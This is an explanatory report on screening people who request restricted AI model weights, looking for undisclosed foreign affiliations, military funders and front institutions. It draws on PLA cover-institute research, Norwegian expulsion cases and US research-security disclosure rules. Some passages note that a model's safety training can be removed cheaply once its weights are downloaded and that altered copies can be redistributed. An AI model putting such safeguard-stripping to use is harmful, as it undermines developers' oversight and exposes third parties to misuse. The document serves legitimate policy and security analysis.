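# Screening People Who Request AI Model Weights for Hidden Foreign Affiliations and Front Institutions

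## What is an access committee trying to find out about a requester?

AI developers keep some models on their own computers and let customers use them through an account, and they publish others for anyone to download. They judge a smaller group too capable to publish but useful enough to science that outside researchers should have copies. Researchers apply for a copy, and the developer sends one to those it approves. An access committee is the group of people who decide on these applications, whether at a developer, a model hub (a website that stores and distributes models) or a research body. The requester is the person or institution applying.

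Much of the decision depends on the requester's affiliation, meaning the university, company or institute they work for. Most stated affiliations are presumably accurate and complete. But some may omit a second employer or a military funder, and an occasional institute may be a front for someone else. A committee that wants to keep a model away from a foreign army or intelligence service has to tell these cases apart, usually from a short form and public information.

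### What weights are, and why nobody can take them back

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes levels of access ranging from models that outsiders cannot use, to models offered through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that users can download and run themselves.

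Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and users only send requests and receive answers. The provider can monitor how people use the model, limit their requests, repair its safeguards, close an account or withdraw the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. The holder can retrain the copy, combine it with other models or pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Built-in refusals offer little protection at that stage. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

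Hubs can delete a model from their pages, which stops casual users, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) adds that one bad decision about public weights can cause damage anywhere and indefinitely, because people can copy the files and keep them. By contrast, OpenAI keeps control of the model when it gives selected life-science institutions special access. Their staff get more detailed answers on sensitive biology, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. If OpenAI learned that one of those institutions was working for a foreign army, it could end the access the same day.

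Some research cannot be done without a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that some work on how models function internally needs the parameters themselves, which a programming interface does not provide. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), add peer review, reproducibility and further development of the tool as reasons to share weights. Restricted downloads are a compromise. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends them for models that exceed a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefit, citing as precedents dbGaP and the UK Biobank, two biomedical data collections open only to approved researchers. *Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity* makes a similar case for high-risk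 biological models, arguing that only a small community of researchers has a legitimate need for them. Toh and Jain accept gated downloads for capable models below the frontier, but would not let anyone download the most capable ones.

A restricted download gives the developer less control than the name suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of publicly downloadable models: broader access, easier customisation, local use, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. Approving requesters one by one removes only the first. The other four still apply to everyone who receives the file. For riskier tools, Carter and Butchello recommend a licence clause that forbids sharing, but a requester who has lied about his employer is unlikely to obey it. The main safeguard is therefore the decision to approve a requester.

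### One request, from form to download

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules, is an ordinary example. Its source code is public, but the weights go only to people at non-commercial organisations who request them. Boston University has published instructions for its researchers on how to do this.

The researcher opens an online form and enters a full name, a work email address, a country of residence and a Google account for the download. The researcher also enters the name, country and website of one affiliated non-commercial organisation. If the organisation has no website, the researcher can give a LinkedIn page or an official company listing that confirms it exists. The only question on the second page is whether the researcher intends to share the weights with colleagues in the same organisation.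 The researcher then accepts the terms and submits the form. Google decides at its sole discretion whether to grant access, and replies within a few hours to a few days. A successful requester gets an emailed link to one file of about a gigabyte and saves it to a directory at the university. The file carries an identifier unique to that request, and Google may keep a record of the download.

A researcher's affiliation establishes eligibility, since commercial users may not have the weights, and gives Google an email domain and a public page to check. But the form has no field for a second appointment or for the source of the researcher's funding. It also defines government bodies as non-commercial, so the affiliation question separates companies from everyone else and does little to separate civilian from military users. That is not a fault in a form that appears to be aimed mainly at commercial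 use, but it means a requester with a hidden military sponsor could fill in every field truthfully.

Many forms collect less information. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that users of gated models on the model hub Hugging Face often only have to agree to share a username and an email address.

### Four situations behind a stated affiliation

Suppose a professor of structural biology at a civilian university abroad requests a model's weights. People often use "foreign ties" for at least four different things that could be true of her.

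A requester may work for a foreign institution and say so. This involves no deception and is usually lawful. The University of Hong Kong (HKU), for example, tells its researchers to enter their HKU email address on the AlphaFold 3 form, so a committee reading such a request knows which institution it is dealing with. The committee may still refuse if the university is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence. It would then be applying a rule to an affiliation it already knows about.

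A requester may hold a second post that she has not mentioned, such as a part-time chair or a contract with a laboratory in another country. This is an undisclosed affiliation only if somebody asked her to declare it, which a form with room for one organisation does not do. If the form requires her to list all appointments, knowingly omitting one is deceptive and may breach a contract or a law, even if the post itself is legal. She may also omit one innocently, because she does not think an unpaid honorary title counts or has forgotten a visiting post that ended last year.

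In the third case, her only employer is the university, but the money for this project comes from a defence ministry or a state security body. Everything she has written about her job is true, and a call to her department would confirm it. Military funding of civilian research is common and often public, including in the United States, so the funding alone shows no wrongdoing. She deceives the committee if it asks who pays for the work and she conceals the answer. She may not know the answer if the money reached her through a colleague's larger grant.

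The university a requester names, or the institute within it, may also be a front institution, which is a body, real or existing only on paper, whose name hides the military or state organisation behind it. A requester can give the name of such an institution without lying about herself, and a junior researcher might not even know what is behind it. Whether anyone has broken a law depends on the country and on what the institution certified to obtain the weights. Researchers have documented cases in which military bodies published or recruited under civilian names.

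A check that works on one of these situations can fail on another. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that researchers apply through their home institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the intended use. A conscientious university that keeps records of outside appointments could catch an undeclared second post this way, and perhaps an undeclared military grant. But a front institution would vouch for its own people. Feldman and colleagues leave it to the model's host to decide which institutions to trust, so the committee would still have to identify front institutions itself.

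Foreign nationality is not one of the four. A foreign citizen may have no employer or funder outside the country where she lives, and a citizen of the developer's own country may have a concealed contract with a foreign military institute. Nationality does matter under US export rules, which treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Those rules determine whether a licence is necessary, but they don't help a committee tell whether the person is hiding a sponsor.

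Nondisclosure does not prove espionage. A committee would need different evidence to conclude that a requester was passing the model to a foreign intelligence service. People withhold information for reasons that have nothing to do with a sponsor. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Full disclosure does not prove that a requester will protect the weights either, since a researcher who has declared every post and grant can still give them away.

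### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive occurs when a check flags an innocent requester, and a false negative occurs when it clears a requester with hidden sponsorship. Innocent requesters who are flagged lose work and sometimes reputation, while false negatives mostly harm other people, against whom the sponsor may later use the model.

Requesters who are refused may not be told why, so they can't tell whether they made a clerical error or are suspected of spying. In *Gated Models*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, someone hosting a Stanford laboratory's medical models complained that the website had no way to enter a reason for a rejection, and that a reason sent through the API did not appear on the requester's page. The requesters in that case had made mistakes on the form. Boston University warns that Google will reject an AlphaFold 3 request if the researcher enters a university address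 in the field for the Google account.

Screening will probably produce more false positives for some kinds of institution than for others. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-resourced institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A new institute in a poor country can look much like a front, because both may have a short history, a thin website and few publications. A committee that becomes stricter about these signs will catch more fronts but also turn away more real institutes.

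False negatives are harder to count. An innocent researcher who is refused can complain, but a requester with a hidden sponsor who receives the weights has good reason to keep quiet, so a committee's records could show no false negatives however many there were. A single false negative may be enough to do the harm. Tse and colleagues describe how a well-equipped team can strip a model's safeguards and release the altered version, which people without special skills can then download and run.

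### What research security offers, and where a weights request differs

Universities and research funders have dealt with hidden sponsorship for much longer than AI developers have. Their rules and checks against covert foreign acquisition or influence are called research security, and their record includes disclosure forms, lists of institutions of concern, investigations, and cases that collapsed. Feldman and colleagues observe that the US government has often relied on institutions as intermediaries rather than trying to vet every researcher individually. But most of this experience comes from grants, and a request for weights differs from a grant application in two ways that make the committee's task harder.

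The committee may be private, which leaves it with fewer ways to check a requester than a public funder has. A public funder can make full disclosure a condition of funding, with legal penalties for false answers, and can ask other parts of government what they know. A company can put questions on a form, but it cannot compel a foreign university to answer them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, in its discussion of weight theft, that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have. Requesters may also have less recourse with a private committee. Boston University tells its researchers that its computing staff cannot intervene if Google DeepMind turns them down. Some committees are better equipped to check requesters. Staff at US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they already had people and procedures for verifying collaborators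 and users.

The transfer also happens only once. A grant usually runs for years, with periodic payments and progress reports, so a funder that discovers a concealed appointment in the third year can stop the remaining payments. A committee that makes the same discovery after the download can do much less. The identifier in an AlphaFold 3 file might show whose copy leaked, if the copy turns up with the identifier still in it. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts share lists of people and institutions whose access they have revoked, which could block later requests but would not recover the file already downloaded. Google DeepMind aims to answer AlphaFold 3 requests within two to three business days, so it has only that long to learn about a requester's sponsors before deciding whether to grant access.

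## How have military and state bodies hidden behind civilian names?

The fullest public study of front institutions concerns China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Picking flowers, making honey* (Joske, 2018) estimates how many scientists the PLA had sent to foreign universities and examines how they described their employers. Joske wrote it for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by the Australian government (CNN, *Chinese army scientists exploiting Western universities, report says*, 2018). ASPI exists to give that government ideas on defence and security, and Joske argues for closer scrutiny of visas and tighter export controls. But he lists most of his sources, so readers can follow how he reached his figures.

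### Counting PLA scientists abroad

Joske estimated that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007, excluding medical staff. A 2013 *People's Daily* article reported that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's largest science and technology university, had sent 1,600 people abroad "in recent years". Joske took that to mean since 2007, when the PLA began sending many more people, and got about 230 a year. At that rate, NUDT had sent well over 2,000 by the time he wrote. NUDT scientists accounted for about 80% of the papers that PLA scientists published with foreign colleagues. Joske assumed that they also made up 80% of the travellers, and 2,000 divided by 0.8 is 2,500.

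The phrase "in recent years" is vague, but the estimate does not depend heavily on it. If the newspaper meant ten years, the annual figure falls to 160, and eleven years at that rate still gives about 2,200 people across the whole PLA. The estimate depends more on whether the newspaper's number is right. Joske writes that a second set of public data supported his figure, and that he withheld that data so that nobody would take it down.

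To count the joint papers, he searched Scopus, a large database of scientific literature, for 16 names of PLA institutions. Three of the names were covers, and he could include papers published under them only because he had already worked out which institutions used them. He then used each country's share of the papers to estimate how many people had gone there, which gave roughly 500 each for the United States and Britain and 300 each for Australia and Canada. He concedes that a paper with authors in two foreign countries counts twice.

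Most of these travellers appear to have been open about where they came from. Joske found 24 new cases in which PLA scientists used some form of cover, at least 17 of them on trips to Australia. The 24 cases are about 1% of the 2,500 travellers, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many PLA scientists abroad hide their employer. About half of the travellers went on short visits, and few of those left any trace online, so Joske had little to check them against. Australia probably accounts for so many of the cases because Joske, an Australian researcher, looked hardest at Australian universities.

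People can also disagree about who counts as a military scientist. Most of the people the PLA sent abroad seem to have been "civilian cadres", who belong to the PLA but do technical work rather than combat. They might sincerely answer "no" to a question about military service. US prosecutors faced this kind of dispute in several visa-fraud cases that they later dropped.

### Paper institutes, old names and real universities

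The PLA's Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has an engineering university in Xi'an. Some of the university's scientists tell foreigners that they work at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, which appears to exist only on paper. Joske identified at least five who had travelled as visiting scholars under that name. One was Major General Hu Changhua, a leading missile expert, who spent four months at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany in 2008. Between 2000 and 2015, more English-language papers appeared under the institute's name than under the university's.

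An access committee that treated a short publication list as a warning sign would have cleared the Xi'an institute, because its authors were working scientists who published a great deal. The same check could flag new institutes in poor countries, which often have short lists. Some PLA scientists also had LinkedIn profiles that named their cover institute, so such a profile does not establish that an employer exists.

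The Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping was a real military institute until 1999, when the PLA merged it into the PLA Information Engineering University, which trains signals intelligence officers and plays a major part in cyber operations. The old name stayed in use, but with the word "PLA" dropped. Joske found nearly 300 papers published under it since 2000. He also found several visiting scholars who had used it, including a navigation specialist who spent a year at Curtin University in Australia.

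Chinese military scientists used the name inconsistently at a conference at the University of New South Wales in December 2015. The programme listed 40 of them, nine of whom gave the Zhengzhou institute as their employer. Most of the others openly named NUDT or a research institute of China's largest arms manufacturer, and some named the Information Engineering University itself. So colleagues from one university attended the same event under two names, one military and one civilian. Joske could not tell whether each scientist chose freely or the choice depended on the sensitivity of the work. Habit may explain some of it, since departments everywhere keep using old names after a merger. A committee that found out the institute had closed would still not know why a requester was using its name.

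In other cases the institution is real and civilian, but the person does not work there. Yang Jian, who later became a member of New Zealand's parliament, had taught intelligence officers at the PLA Foreign Languages Institute in Luoyang. In his application for New Zealand residency, he wrote that he had worked at Luoyang University, a civilian institution. He later told reporters that "the system asked me to use the partner university". Joske mentions a similar case from 2007, in which a PLA specialist in antisatellite weapons went to the University of Michigan claiming to be from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Looking up either institution would have confirmed only that it existed. To check the affiliation, a committee would have had to ask the institution whether the person worked there and trust the answer.

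### Two names on one paper

The most widely used cover name in Joske's study is the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute. Joske searched Scopus for three versions of the name in October 2018 and found 1,317 papers. Scientists had also used the name to attend conferences in China and abroad, and one had worked on wireless communications at McMaster University in Canada in 2011. Seven people from the institute were on the programme of a 2014 signal-processing conference on Australia's Gold Coast, which staff from American, Australian and South Korean defence research agencies also attended.

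Chinese journals often print an article's title, abstract and author details in both Chinese and English. Joske compared the two versions in a mathematics paper from 2010. The Chinese version listed the first author's employer as the PLA Information Engineering University, while the English version listed it as the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute. Since both described the same author in the same paper, the English name had to be another label for the military university, or for some part of it.

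Joske traced a sample of authors who had listed the institute as their employer and showed that nearly all of them worked at the military university. He does not give the size of the sample. A translator's mistake could explain the name on one paper, but it is a poor explanation for that many papers when almost every author he checked worked at the same university.

The authors did not try to hide their employer from people who read Chinese. A public journal printed the military affiliation a few lines away from the civilian one. The civilian name worked as cover because foreign hosts relied on the English version.

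### Hu Xiaoxiang in Norway

In January 2015 Norway ordered a Chinese doctoral student, Hu Xiaoxiang, and his supervisor to leave the country. Hu had spent more than two years on a wind power project at the University of Agder, where his supervisor, who had German and Iranian citizenship, was a professor. The authorities had concluded that Hu's research could help develop hypersonic cruise missiles. The South China Morning Post's *China rebukes Norway for expelling Chinese academic* reported that both men denied the allegations and went to court, and that the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "baseless".

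The two had written five papers together on hypersonic vehicles with air-breathing engines, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A Norwegian government grant for offshore wind energy research had supported Hu's work. This mismatch proves little, because engineers use much of the same mathematics to control turbines and aircraft. All five papers gave Hu's affiliation as the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology.

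On 14 September 2015 the Oslo District Court ruled that Hu's expulsion was invalid. The expulsion had barred him from the whole Schengen area, and the government had a month to appeal, according to *China glad to see court ruling against scholar's expulsion from Norway* (2015), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Hu's lawyer said that nothing in the case showed that Hu was part of research collaboration with China on missiles and weapons.

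The supervisor won the same month. According to *Utvisning i sikkerhetssaker* (2016), a law thesis at the University of Bergen, the court found that the security service had not proved its suspicion that he was taking part in military research for China's benefit, and that his conduct posed no real risk to public safety. The thesis notes that such cases are awkward because the research the government objected to was lawful and was the reason the professor had a right to live in Norway.

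The government appealed in the supervisor's case and won in June 2016. According to a news report, *Expelled researcher anchor verdict* (2016), the appeal court gave weight to the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment's assessment that his work was likely to contribute to a new Chinese long-distance missile. His lawyer said he would appeal again, and objected in particular to the idea that helping to publish papers in open journals could count as exporting technology. Joske could not establish whether the government had appealed in Hu's case.

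Joske published the evidence about Hu's employer three years after the first ruling, most of it from the website of the missile research centre at the Rocket Force's university in Xi'an. According to the site, Hu won an award in 2014 for a doctoral thesis on hypersonic aircraft, written under General Hu Changhua. In the same year he received 250,000 renminbi from the Chinese government for a three-year project on the subject, and in 2016 the centre described him as a lecturer. Shortly after the expulsion, Hu published a paper that listed him at the Rocket Force's university in the Chinese abstract and at the Xi'an Research Institute in the English one.

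Neither the university nor the paper institute came up in the ruling on the supervisor or in the press coverage. The court has not released its ruling on Hu, so the judges in his case may have seen evidence that the public has not. Joske thinks the Norwegian authorities probably knew about the affiliation and kept it classified. The public argument was about whether certain papers on control theory could help someone build a missile, which is hard even for specialists to judge. It was much easier to establish whether Hu worked for a missile university, and some of the evidence was on a Chinese website.

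If that evidence had been public in 2015, it would have established that Hu's employer was a military body using a civilian name, but not that he took anything from Norway that he could not have read in a journal. Joske does not report what Hu told the University of Agder about his background when he applied.

### Nuclear scientists, intelligence officers and invented scholars

Some laboratories with a military parent do civilian-style research. The Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR), in China, studies how materials behave under extreme pressure. In 2020 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List as "owned by, operated by, or directly affiliated with" the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. *China National Security Academic Fund*, an official Chinese document translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,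 describes the academy as the country's only unit for developing and producing nuclear weapons. A 2024 Canadian government list calls HPSTAR an "alias" of the academy, according to the Stanford Review, a student newspaper.

HPSTAR has laboratories, staff and a long list of publications, so a committee could confirm that it exists without learning anything about its parent. The connection was not entirely hidden, though, because some of its papers acknowledge a grant from the academy's research fund, and a reader who recognised the fund's initials could have followed this up. It's unclear how far HPSTAR deceived anyone. An institute can belong to a weapons academy without denying it, and the Entity List entry concerns ownership and control, not what HPSTAR told its foreign partners.

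The academy's scientists were travelling abroad long before HPSTAR existed. Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* recounts that five visitors from Beijing attended a physics conference in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1989. The head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos National Laboratory met their plane and showed them round the atomic museum. Within a year or two, it emerged that all five were senior scientists at the academy.

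Intelligence officers have also used academic bodies to approach people who already had the knowledge they wanted. In November 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal trade secrets from aviation companies. Prosecutors said that he had used false names and presented himself as a representative of a provincial science and technology association. An engineer from GE Aviation had accepted an invitation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, and both the university and the talk were genuine. The Strategist's *China's military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities* calls Xu's partnership with the university "the tip of the iceberg". An officer like Xu would be unlikely to apply to an access committee himself, but a researcher he had befriended might. The researcher's stated affiliation would be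 correct, and the researcher might not know who the officer really was.

Russian intelligence officers have entered universities under invented identities. In June 2022 the Dutch intelligence service announced that it had stopped a Russian officer from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court. He had posed as a Brazilian for years and earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University under a false name. Four months later, Norwegian police arrested a visiting researcher at the university in Tromsø who also claimed to be Brazilian. They later identified him as Mikhail Mikushin, a Russian, who returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Both men had real university places, which the universities could have confirmed in good faith. A committee that checked only the institution would have approved either man, and checking identity documents would have helped only if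 it exposed the false nationality.

### What has changed since 2018

The ASPI study's author told Times Higher Education, in *Western universities urged to rethink Chinese military ties*, that many universities seemed not to have known that PLA scientists were training on their campuses. Later work suggests that universities remained unaware, though it offers less evidence on whether scientists still travel under the names of institutes that exist only on paper.

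In *Generalen og kandidaten*, Fjeld (2023) describes his investigation for the Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet of a doctoral student from NUDT. The student was at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim from early 2017 to spring 2019 and had access to confidential data from the energy company Equinor. NUDT used no cover name in this case, and it states on its English website that it is under the direct leadership of China's Central Military Commission. However, the student's main supervisor in China, a professor, was also a major general in the PLA and had developed systems for its missile force. NTNU said it had not known about these other roles.

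The damage may have been slight. Equinor said the data would pose no security risk if leaked, and NTNU had no sign that the student had misused them. But the case shows how much work checking one person can take. Fjeld learned of the confidential data in June 2022 from a line near the end of a scientific article. He then searched Chinese news sites, social media and university pages, and set aside part of November and all of December for the story about the general. Only Chinese sources had what he needed. NUDT had apparently posted nothing on its English site since 2019, while its Chinese site regularly carried photographs of students in uniform.

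The Norwegian press has found further cases. SKUP's *De syv sønner* (2025) describes an investigation into Norwegian research with Chinese defence universities. It cites a 2024 article about a scientist who went from a Chinese defence laboratory to quantum research in Norway and then back to a defence university. One Chinese researcher denied everything the journalist put to him, so the journalist had to decide whether to trust him or the documents.

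*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identified nearly 1,800 papers from January 2019 to July 2025 that American institutions had written with laboratories that the Chinese government itself designates as defence laboratories. The papers involved 45 such laboratories, and 313 of the papers acknowledged US federal funding. Most of the laboratories leave the words "defense" or "national defense" out of their official English names, so an American scientist who read only English could work with one without seeing either term.

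Stoff and his co-authors work for a non-profit that campaigns for stronger research security, and they want Congress to cut off research funding for scientists who work with such laboratories. They say a basic internet search or ASPI's public tracker of Chinese universities would have identified many but not all of the 45. They concede that a joint paper reveals little about what the partners did together.

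A shortened English name is much weaker evidence of deception than an institute that exists only on paper. The laboratory is real, and an honest requester might also copy its official English name onto a form, so treating every such omission as a lie would produce false positives. Neither Fjeld nor Stoff and colleagues repeated Joske's search for people travelling under cover, so nobody has shown whether the practice has grown or died out.

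### Why the record consists of failed covers

Outsiders learned about the PLA's cover institutes because the same organisations had published the truth elsewhere. Joske relied on Chinese abstracts that contradicted the English ones and on a missile centre's website that listed Hu's awards. Fjeld relied on an army newspaper and a general's public career. Neither would have had anything to report without these discrepancies, and their work can't show how many cover institutes left no contradiction to find.

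Evidence of these contradictions can also disappear. NUDT's Chinese website was unreachable from abroad from September to December 2022, and for most of that time Fjeld had to rely on Google's stored copies. He could not tell whether the university had taken the site down or only blocked foreign visitors.

An access committee therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how common such covers are, because nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. It also can't measure how good its checks are by testing them on the institutes in Xi'an and Zhengzhou. Those names have been public since 2018, so a check that flags them may still miss a front that nobody has exposed.

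## What must researchers disclose about foreign ties, and what do the rules miss?

Joske and Fjeld uncovered hidden employers by searching Chinese sources, one person or institute at a time. The US government relies more on disclosure, requiring scientists who want federal research money to declare their foreign posts and funding. Those who lie can lose the grant or their job, and a few have gone to prison. An access committee could ask many of the same questions on its own form, but its penalties for a false answer would be much weaker.

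### The two common forms

The current rules go back to National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which the White House issued in 2021. *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (Bell, 2026) reviews the system for university administrators. The memorandum directed agencies to standardise what researchers disclose, warn them of the legal consequences of violations, and share information about violations with one another. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must also run a research security program.

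Researchers now fill in two "common forms", one about their posts and one about their funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and three other federal funders require them, according to North Dakota State University's guide *Federal Implementation of Research Security Policies*. NIH made them compulsory on 8 May 2026 after a period of leniency, according to Harvard Medical School's *Biographical Sketch, Current & Pending (Other) Support, and NIH Biographical Sketch Supplement*. The forms apply to "senior/key" people, roughly those who lead a project or contribute substantially to it.

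NIH's *Biographical Sketch Common Form* defines an appointment as any titled academic, professional or institutional position, whether paid or not. Part-time, visiting, adjunct and honorary posts all count.

The second form, NIH's *Current and Pending (Other) Support Common Form*, covers every active project and pending proposal, regardless of who funds it or whether the money goes to the university or directly to the researcher. It also covers in-kind support, such as laboratory space, equipment and staff, if it is worth $5,000 or more and requires some of the researcher's time. Researchers must report money from a foreign talent program even if it came through an intermediary, as well as any consulting contract that requires them to hide their tie to the client. The university generally has to send NIH copies of contracts for foreign appointments and jobs, with translations of any that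 are not in English.

An administrator can help prepare the forms, but only the researcher can certify them as "current, accurate, and complete". The university separately certifies that its staff know about the ban on certain talent programs and have made their own certifications. According to *Updated Notices*, from the University of California, San Francisco, NIH researchers repeat the talent-program certification every year. Bell argues that these rules have shifted legal liability from universities towards individuals. Under a 2021 defence act, a university can largely protect itself by telling researchers what they must disclose, as long as it did not know of an omission and is not controlled by the researcher responsible.

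NIH estimates that each form takes two hours on average. That may be reasonable for a grant worth several hundred thousand dollars, but researchers would probably resent it for a model download.

### Which talent programs the law forbids

A talent program is a state-backed scheme that pays researchers abroad to work for, or move to, institutions in the sponsoring country. The White House science office defined the term broadly in February 2024. The University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* explains that an honorary title or free travel can be enough compensation for an arrangement to qualify. Researchers on federal grants must disclose such arrangements, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 forbids only a narrower class, the "malign foreign talent recruitment program".

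The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, has three elements, and an arrangement must meet all of them. The researcher must receive something of value, such as a salary, research funds, travel, a title or a promise of future payment. It must come from a foreign government, or from an organisation that is based in a foreign country, funded by it or affiliated with it. In exchange, the researcher must do or accept at least one of nine things:

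- transfer intellectual property or non-public information without authorisation, where a US organisation owns it or a federal grant paid for it;
- recruit other researchers or trainees into the program;
- set up a laboratory or company, or take a post, in breach of a federal grant's standard terms;
- sign a contract that she cannot end except in extraordinary circumstances;
- accept limits on her capacity to carry out a federal grant, or do work that substantially duplicates it;
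- apply for and win money from the sponsoring government, with the foreign institution as recipient;
- leave her US institution or funder out of acknowledgements, against their rules;
- hide her participation from her employer or the federal funder;
- take on a conflict of interest or of commitment that breaches the grant's terms.

The last element is the sponsor, which must be China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country the Secretary of State has designated, or an organisation based in one of them. An academic institution or talent program elsewhere also qualifies if it is on lists drawn up under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act.

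Suppose an American professor receives $50,000 a year from a university in Wuhan under a contract that forbids her to tell her own university. That arrangement counts as malign. It would not meet the first element if she received no money, travel, title or other benefit. It would not meet the second if the Wuhan university paid her for an ordinary summer course that she had declared, could leave at any time and could teach without breaching her grant. A secret contract with an unlisted university in Lyon would not meet the third, although hiding it would still break the disclosure rules.

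Congress also protected ordinary scientific contact. Under the U.S. Code, agencies' policies may not forbid researchers from publishing, attending international conferences, advising foreign students or writing them references, unless a listed institution or program funds, organises or manages the activity. Agencies must avoid targeting people by race, ethnicity or national origin.

The main weakness of this definition for an access committee is that it does not depend on whether the sponsor is military. A researcher whose grant from a foreign defence ministry is ordinary and carries none of the nine conditions could truthfully certify that she belongs to no malign program. On a federal application, the grant would appear on the second form, but a committee that copied only the certification requirement would not learn about it.

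### What talent contracts asked for

Several of the nine conditions resemble clauses in contracts from China's Thousand Talents program, which began in 2008. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that some of these contracts contained nondisclosure provisions and some could not be ended without the Chinese side's permission. It also found that contracts could encourage members to set up "shadow labs" in China that repeated their American research.

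*Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (Lauer, 2021) shows how much money can be involved. Lauer, who ran NIH's external grants, describes real cases with the identities removed. One scientist held a full-time job at an American medical school and a full-time "Talents" contract with a foreign university. The contract provided $1 million in start-up funds, $250,000 a year for research, a salary of more than $100,000 and a $75,000 housing allowance. When the school asked about it, he said the award was "just an honor, nothing more." The school then found his signed application and contract. These are NIH's accounts, without the scientists' side, but it seems unlikely that he misunderstood a contract for a second full-time job.

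The programs later became harder to track. Chinese authorities began removing online references to Thousand Talents in 2018, after American officials drew attention to it. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, under China's industry ministry, did not publish the names of its award winners. A form that asks about Thousand Talents by name would therefore miss recruits to newer programs, and a committee would have no public list of Qiming winners to check answers against. Asking about contract terms avoids the problem of changing names, but it relies on requesters to describe those terms honestly.

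### What happens to someone who lies

To convict a researcher of making a false statement to the government, Bell explains, federal prosecutors must prove that the person acted knowingly and willfully and that the falsehood was material, meaning that it bore on an official decision. Two acquittals show how much the wording and timing of the question matter. A court acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of false-statement charges partly because prosecutors had not proved that he knew his answers were false. His disclosure form also predated the grant application by more than two years. An appeals court overturned the conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, by two votes to one. He had filed the disputed disclosure after the agencies awarded his grants, so the majority reasoned that it could not have influenced their decisions.

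A committee can easily avoid both problems by asking before it decides, defining its terms, and stating on the form that the answer will affect the decision.

The other main penalty is financial. In one of Lauer's cases, a medical school repaid NIH more than $1 million for research that a foreign agency was also funding. The Van Andel Research Institute paid $5.5 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Bell notes, however, that the government has mostly used the act against institutions and in healthcare fraud cases.

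A private committee could reproduce some of this with a form and a licence:

| In a US grant | In a private release of weights |
|---|---|
| The researcher and the university both certify | The committee can require both signatures before the download |
| The university supplies foreign contracts, with translations | The committee can ask for them and refuse anyone who declines |
| The agency can suspend or end the grant | The developer can end the licence and refuse later models, but the holder still has the file |
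| The government can recover money | The licence can set damages, if a court where the holder lives will enforce them |
| Prosecutors can charge false statements to the government | A lie to a company is not a false statement to the government, though it might amount to fraud |
| Agencies share information about violations | Hosts can share the names of people whose access they have revoked |

The signatures and contracts are the most useful of these because they come before the download. An institution's signature does not help, however, if the institution is itself a front.

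The committee could also ask federally funded requesters for a copy of their latest common forms. Many American scientists will have a recent set, because agencies accept signatures only up to 12 months old. Requesters would have little extra to write, and anyone who lied on the forms would already have lied to the government. But the forms contain unpublished research plans, which some scientists would reasonably refuse to show to a company.

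### Does it help to ask, if liars will lie?

The usual argument for asking requesters about foreign ties is that a committee can act on a false answer more easily than on a tie nobody asked about, even though someone secretly working for an army will presumably say no. Lauer's cases partly support this. One scientist had told his medical school that he gave a few lectures abroad, and had ticked "no" when asked about outside research. He was running a full laboratory at a foreign university on a six-month contract. Once the school found out, the dispute was about whether he had told the truth, which is much easier to settle than whether his foreign work had harmed the United States.

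But NIH found the false answers only by comparing the forms with what it had already learned from universities, law enforcement, tips, and discrepancies in papers and grant records. If a committee discovers a lie before the download, it can refuse the request without judging the requester's motives, but a lie discovered later is much less useful to it.

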